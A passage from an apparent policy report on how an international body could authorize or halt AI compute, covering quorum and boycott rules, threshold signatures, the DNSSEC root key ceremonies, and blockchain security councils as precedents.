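In every row, the attendance quorum made the side with minority support more likely to win. Boycotts helped the status quo when most of the group wanted change. When most of the group preferred the status quo, change won more often because some of that majority did not vote, while supporters of change made more effort to do so. Requiring three yes votes favoured the status quo by about four percentage points in every row and, unlike the attendance quorum, did not significantly increase boycotts.

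A council of governments differs from an electorate in ways that could make boycotts more or less common. Voting is almost effortless for a diplomat, so nobody would stay away to save effort. But the students did not know what others in their group preferred, whereas governments usually know before a meeting how most of the others will vote. Six governments could count the likely votes, see that they would lose, and agree to stay away. Their absence would be public, which might deter them if the danger seemed serious.

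### Remedies for the two-thirds quorum

The September draft requires a simple majority for most decisions and a quorum of ten out of 15 members, the combination that gives six members the most to gain by staying away. The five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto on the draft's council, but with one ally they could stop any vote by not attending. The United States and China would need four allies. Six absences would let an emergency limit on AI training lapse and would also prevent the council from raising the permanent limits.

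The simplest remedy would be to let each government name several alternates with full power to vote, so that an illness or a cancelled flight would not leave the council without a quorum. A stronger remedy is a substitute board, which *H. R. 1865* (U.S. Congress, 2019) created for the Export-Import Bank after the bank's long shutdown. If the bank has no quorum for 120 days in a row, three senior trade and finance officials join any remaining directors and act in the board's place. The officials can send deputies to vote on deals of up to $100 million. The substitute board can approve transactions but cannot change the bank's policies.

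A compute body could adopt the same division of powers, with a caretaker group that could renew existing authorizations but not change their terms. The group would have to take over within hours or days, because weekly authorizations would expire long before 120 days had passed. It would also need to be permanent, whereas the Export-Import Bank's provision expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed only three directors on the bank's board, so one departure would leave it without a quorum.

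Remote signing would also reduce accidental absences, and would suit a council that may have to vote within 24 hours. But members who sign from home may not discuss the evidence first, and discussion improved decisions in Goeree and Yariv's experiments. A video meeting before the signing would preserve some of that benefit. Alternates and remote signing would not stop a boycott, but they would make accidental absences rare, so a boycotting government would find it harder to blame a scheduling problem.

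Another option is to count members who abstain as present. In 1890 opponents of a measure in the US House of Representatives tried to deny the House a quorum by sitting in the chamber but refusing to answer the roll call. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the clerk record them as present. Counting abstainers would not stop a boycott, because governments planning one would not attend, but it would help governments that want to avoid taking sides, since they could attend without affecting the result. However, if ten members attended and seven abstained, two votes to one could decide whether an emergency limit continued. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes would prevent this.

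The quorum could also be lower at a second meeting. If fewer than ten members attended the first, the council could meet again two days later with a quorum of eight. A boycott would then need eight members, who could defeat the motion just as easily by voting against it. The council could fit both meetings into the 30 days before an emergency limit lapsed. A body that renewed authorizations weekly would have to hold its first vote early in the week, and two days might be too long to wait for a vote to halt compute in an emergency.

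Separate quorums let the drafters decide which side an absence helps. MIRI's drafters worry most about missed halts, so they might want a quorum of eight for keeping an emergency limit and ten for loosening a permanent one. Six absentees could then block the loosening of a permanent limit but could not end an emergency limit. If chips needed renewed authorization to keep running, drafters with the same worry would set a higher quorum for renewing it than for halting the chips early. The higher quorum for renewal would make accidental halts more likely. Members would also probably argue about which quorum applied to a proposal that tightened one limit and loosened another.

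The table compares these changes, and the option of dropping the attendance quorum, for a vote to keep an emergency limit in force.

| Change to the September draft | Absentees needed to stop the vote | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | A minority can end the limit by staying away |
| Alternates and remote signing | 6 | Prevents only accidental absence |
| Abstainers count as present | 6 | Very few votes may decide |
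| Quorum falls to 8 at a second meeting | 8 | Delay of a few days |
| Quorum of 8 to restrict, 10 to loosen | 8 | Disputes over which quorum applies |
| No attendance quorum, at least 6 yes votes and more yes than no | 10 | Six members can decide while nine are away |

Dropping the attendance quorum and requiring six yes votes would probably suit the September draft best. The draft already lets six votes decide when ten members attend and all vote, so this would keep the same level of support. Opponents would have to attend and outvote the supporters. With alternates and remote signing, they could do so even at a day's notice.

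If the drafters want six members to be able to block a decision, they could use a rejection quorum, under which six no votes defeat a motion however many members vote yes. Six governments would keep the blocking power they have under the present draft, but they would have to attend and vote openly to use it.

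## Systems that already need several signatures to run or stop

Governments can argue about whether a quorum was met or a complaint was valid. They have less to argue about when a computer checks whether there are enough signatures. Such checks already protect the internet's address book and some of the money on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly.

### How several people can hold one key

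The simplest k-of-n system collects separate signatures. Each member has a private key. The chip stores the n matching public keys and runs if it receives at least k valid signatures. The three weekly signatures in *d/acc* would probably work like this, with k and n both equal to three.

The alternative is to split a single key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose five members want to share a key, any three of them should be able to use it, and the key is the number 7. Someone picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve:

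f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The key is the height of the curve at x = 0. Member 1 gets the height at x = 1, which is 12, and the other four get 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three members can work out its height at zero. For members 1, 2 and 3 the calculation is

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7.

Two members can't do this, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use only the remainders after division by a very large prime number, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key. To require k members instead of three, the designer uses a curve with powers of x up to k − 1.

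Shamir's method is weak when members need the key repeatedly, because they have to put the whole key together on a machine to sign anything. Whoever controls that machine could copy the key and sign alone from then on.

Threshold signatures avoid this. In one common type, called BLS after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, a signature is the key multiplied by a value H that anyone can compute from the message. H is a point on a special kind of curve, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key. Members 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their own share by H and publish the results, 12H, 23H and 40H. Anyone can then combine them:

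3 × 12H − 3 × 23H + 40H = 7H

The result is the same signature the whole key would have produced, though nobody assembled the key. Members can also create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

| | Separate signatures | Split key, rebuilt for use | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | n public keys and the number k | 1 public key | 1 public key |
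| Can the chip tell who signed? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the whole key exist in one place? | There is no single key | Yes, whenever members sign | Not if members create it jointly |
| Replacing a member | Every chip needs a new public key | Members need new shares | Members need new shares |

Threshold signatures would make it much easier to change the membership of a compute body, since nobody would have to update millions of chips. But any k former members who kept their old shares could still sign together. A threshold signature would also show only that some k members had cooperated, whereas separate signatures would identify a government that secretly signed an extension of old rules. That is a good reason for rival states to prefer separate signatures, despite the extra work.

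Splitting a key also creates a danger that ordinary voting does not have. If three of the five members lose their shares and no copy of the key exists, nobody can ever sign again, whereas three members who refuse to sign can change their minds later.

### The keys to the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An addition called DNSSEC signs the answers so that a computer can detect forgeries. These signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list at the top of the system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organization, controls the master key, called the key signing key, through a subsidiary that performs the IANA functions. The subsidiary uses this key to approve the working keys that another company, Verisign, uses to sign the root zone from day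 to day.

DNSSEC signing of the internet's root zone is probably the closest existing example of a global system that lapses by default unless renewed. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature made with the master key to at most 21 days of validity. If new signatures ran out, computers around the world that check DNSSEC would start rejecting genuine answers, and websites and email would stop working for their users.

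The master key sits inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony" to make enough signatures for the next quarter. Each site has seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, and three of them must insert their smartcards before the device will sign. The officers must not be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign. The key that unlocks the backups is protected separately by secret sharing, which requires five of seven shares. Every year, the seven shareholders must prove that they still have their shares.

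Five of the seven officers at a site would have to refuse to block signing there. Since the operator could move to the other site, stopping the system would take ten refusals among the 14 officers, five at each site. The designers worried far more about someone signing in secret than about officers refusing to sign.

The officers' power is also weaker than a 3-of-7 rule suggests. Their cards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the operator's own safes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, opening a box takes both the officer's key and a "guard key" that a staff member holds. The cards' PIN adds no protection, because the public policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. The device checks that enough cards are present, but only the boxes, safes and witnesses keep staff from using the cards without the officers.

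### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing key ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that a security mechanism on one of the safes had failed. They postponed the ceremony, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users to expect no interruption. Work on the safe began on Friday morning. Late on Saturday, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. The ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late.

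Nobody outside noticed, because the signatures made that day were for the quarter beginning on 1 April. The operator still had more than six weeks left and a complete duplicate site in Virginia. If a compute body had signed on Monday for the week starting on Tuesday, a broken lock would have caused a global halt.

The pandemic was a more serious threat. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of missing a ceremony, only about one ceremony in 5,700 would have fewer than three of the seven present. But travel restrictions kept most of them away at the same time, because ICANN had spread the officers around the world to make it harder for them to conspire. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned of "widespread DNS resolution failure globally in July 2020" if nobody could sign.

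The plan listed four options in order of preference:

| Option | Who would take part | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal attendance in Virginia on 23 April | Officers could not travel freely |
| B | The three Virginia officers who lived in the United States | No margin if one fell ill |
| C | Staff in Los Angeles, no officers in the room | Broke the normal rule on participation |
| D | Nobody: stop signing the root | Operators worldwide would have to switch off DNSSEC checking |

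ICANN chose a version of the third option. The officers whose cards it needed gave their means of access to different staff members in the Los Angeles area. Seven people held the ceremony on 23 April while the officers watched and took part by video, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The Register (2020) reported that the staff had also considered drilling open the deposit boxes.

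Some engineers who follow the ceremonies disliked the plan to use the credentials without their owners present. When it went out for comment in March, Myasoedov (2020) replied that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The ICANN board accepted that trust might suffer and offered an outside auditor, a live video stream and a way for viewers to object during the proceedings.

According to ICANN, the signing sites "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster, so the officers could never really have shut down DNSSEC by refusing to come. Most internet users would be glad of that, but in a compute body the same exception would let whoever ran the signing site cancel a halt. The members would have to decide in advance who could declare a disaster, because an outvoted government might well consider the halt itself to be one.

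### Signatures made in advance

The pandemic ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the next one, in February 2021, covered another nine months, so two ceremonies supplied signatures for a year and a half. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. Emergency rules adopted that April let the operator make signatures that expired later, but it had to keep them locked away until their expiry was no more than 180 days away. Both organizations that handle the root's keys had to agree to this, and their executives had to approve it.

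Signing ahead made an accidental lapse much less likely. Once the nine months of signatures existed, the officers could no longer cause a deliberate lapse by refusing to sign. Only the organizations that stored and published the signatures could have caused one, by withholding them.

Chips could use the same method. Suppose a nine-member body met once a quarter, signed 13 weekly authorizations and left them with a custodian who released one each week. A jammed safe or a cancelled flight would then hardly matter. But if the members discovered a danger in the third week, they could not stop the chips by declining to sign, and would have to tell the custodian to withhold the remaining ten authorizations. The treaty would need a rule for how many members must agree to give that order. Four of nine would fit the earlier example in which a missed halt is 100 times as harmful as a false one. If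 the custodian disobeyed or a thief copied the authorizations, the chips could run until the end of the quarter whatever the members decided.

Releasing a quarterly batch of authorizations one week at a time is better than issuing a single three-month authorization, because someone can stop the releases within a week. How it compares with signing every week depends on how much the members trust the custodian. ICANN could rely on a good deal of trust, because no one with access to the signatures had a reason to want the internet to fail. A government asked to leave 13 weeks of authorizations with an official from a rival country would probably object, and might ask to hold some of the shares needed to unlock them.

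### Changing the lock everywhere at once

Every system that checks DNSSEC needs a copy of the root's public key, so replacing the master key means updating equipment all over the world. ICANN has done it twice. The first change was due in October 2017, but confusing signals from the root servers delayed it by a year, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). The change went smoothly in October 2018.

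ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the second change took eight. In a July 2026 post, ICANN attributed the delay to the pandemic and then to a switch to new hardware, which required a new key. IANA's list of ceremonies shows that staff had already generated a replacement in 2023 and generated another in 2024. They published the 2024 key in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use, so that equipment could automatically add it to its trusted keys. By July 2026, more than 95% of the DNS servers that report their status had done so.

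The root began using the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN said that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

The failures were scattered. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) tested a year-old router whose latest official software, released on 31 August, still trusted only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded but its images didn't, because the router was rejecting genuine answers about the servers that held them. Google's and Cloudflare's DNS services resolved the same names correctly. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that some older mail servers also failed, and email piled up undelivered.

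A compute body would face this problem whenever a member joined, left or lost its key, unless it used threshold signatures. If one in twenty of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips missed an update, about a million would stop. Data centres have professional staff, so they would probably miss fewer updates than home routers. But an owner whose router rejects the root's signatures can switch off the checking, and a governed chip could not allow that without defeating its purpose. Old and new keys would therefore have to overlap for a long time, during which a removed member might still be able to sign.

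### Blockchain councils

Unlike the people who sign for the internet's root, blockchain security councils decide whether a system should run, though their systems are much smaller. The networks Arbitrum and Optimism, for example, process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does but rely on it to hold the underlying money. Programs called smart contracts control that money. A bug in one of them could let a thief take all of it within minutes, so both networks have a council that can intervene faster than an ordinary vote of their users.

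Arbitrum's council has 12 members, elected by the holders of the network's tokens. Nine must sign to change the network's code in an emergency, so any four can block a change. A contract on Ethereum counts the signatures and rejects a change with only eight. If the council does nothing, the network keeps running its existing code, so the equivalent rule for chips is a motion to halt with a 75% threshold.

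The 75% threshold has become something of a standard. L2BEAT, a group that rates the safety of such networks, asks for a council of at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75%. It also wants the members from outside the company behind the network to be numerous enough to block a decision. At those minimums, a council needs six votes to act and three to block. In 2025 L2BEAT added a principle directly relevant to halts, which is that no one with less than 75% of the council's votes should be able to block users' withdrawals indefinitely.

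A smaller group may therefore stop withdrawals only temporarily. For example, the Optimism Foundation, which supports the Optimism network, can trigger a pause on the council's behalf without waiting for most of the members. The pause expires after about three months unless the council extends it. The emergency limits in MIRI's September draft also lapse by default.

A rule that lets a few members order a short halt but requires more votes to extend it deserves more attention than it has received in the AI proposals. In a body of nine, any three members might be able to stop the chips for a week, after which the chips would restart unless five members voted to keep them off. A false alarm would stop the chips for a week at most, which could justify the low threshold. The same three members could call another halt the following week, so the treaty would have to limit repeats. The chips would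 also restart if the members were still arguing when the week ended, which is the wrong default for anyone who thinks that one more week of running them might be fatal.

| System | Needed to act | Enough to block | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root zone, signing at one site | 3 of 7 officers | 5 | Signatures run out and checks fail |
| Root zone, recovering the backup key | 5 of 7 shareholders | 3 | Backups stay locked |
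| Arbitrum, emergency change | 9 of 12 members | 4 | Network keeps running |
| L2BEAT's smallest acceptable council | 6 of 8 members | 3 | Network keeps running |
| Optimism, pausing withdrawals | The foundation can act for the council | None of the council's members needs to agree | Pause ends after about three months |

### When they used the power

Arbitrum's council made its most contested decision in April 2026, after thieves took about $290 million from a project called KelpDAO and moved some of it onto Arbitrum. Within about three days, the council used its emergency power to transfer roughly 30,000 ether, worth some $70 million, to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. The rest of the network kept running. The transfer showed that nine people on the council could move anyone's money without the owner's key.

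The council's action is an awkward precedent for a compute body because it targeted a single account. The power was created to protect a whole network from bugs, but it worked just as well against one account. Members who could authorize chips one at a time would be tempted to use their power the same way, and a government that had fallen out with most of the others could not expect them to use it only against thieves.

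The Sui network had a similar case in May 2025, after someone stole about $220 million from an exchange called Cetus. Sui relies on the operators of its computers, known as validators, rather than a small council. Their voting power depends on how much of the network's currency they hold or represent. Each transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so those with a third can block it by ignoring it. Within hours, validators froze about $160 million by ignoring transactions from the thief's accounts. Recovering the money took a separate vote, which passed with about 90% of the voting power in favour. Critics complained that seizing someone's funds contradicted the network's claim to belong to nobody.

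The threshold for approving transactions on Sui made freezing the money much easier than moving it, without a special rule for freezes. A two-thirds rule for renewing chip authorizations would likewise make it easier to block a renewal than to approve one.

The members of these councils and the validators have much more in common with one another than the members of a compute body would. Most of them own the network's currency or earn a living from it, so they all lose if it collapses, and a member who refuses to sign is usually unconvinced or unavailable. None of them gains a military advantage when the others' computers stop. A mistaken halt to most of the world's AI compute would also do far more harm than a mistaken freeze on withdrawals, after which users get their money a few days late. The root zone's signers do protect something of comparable importance, but in 2020 nearly everyone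 involved was trying to keep it running.
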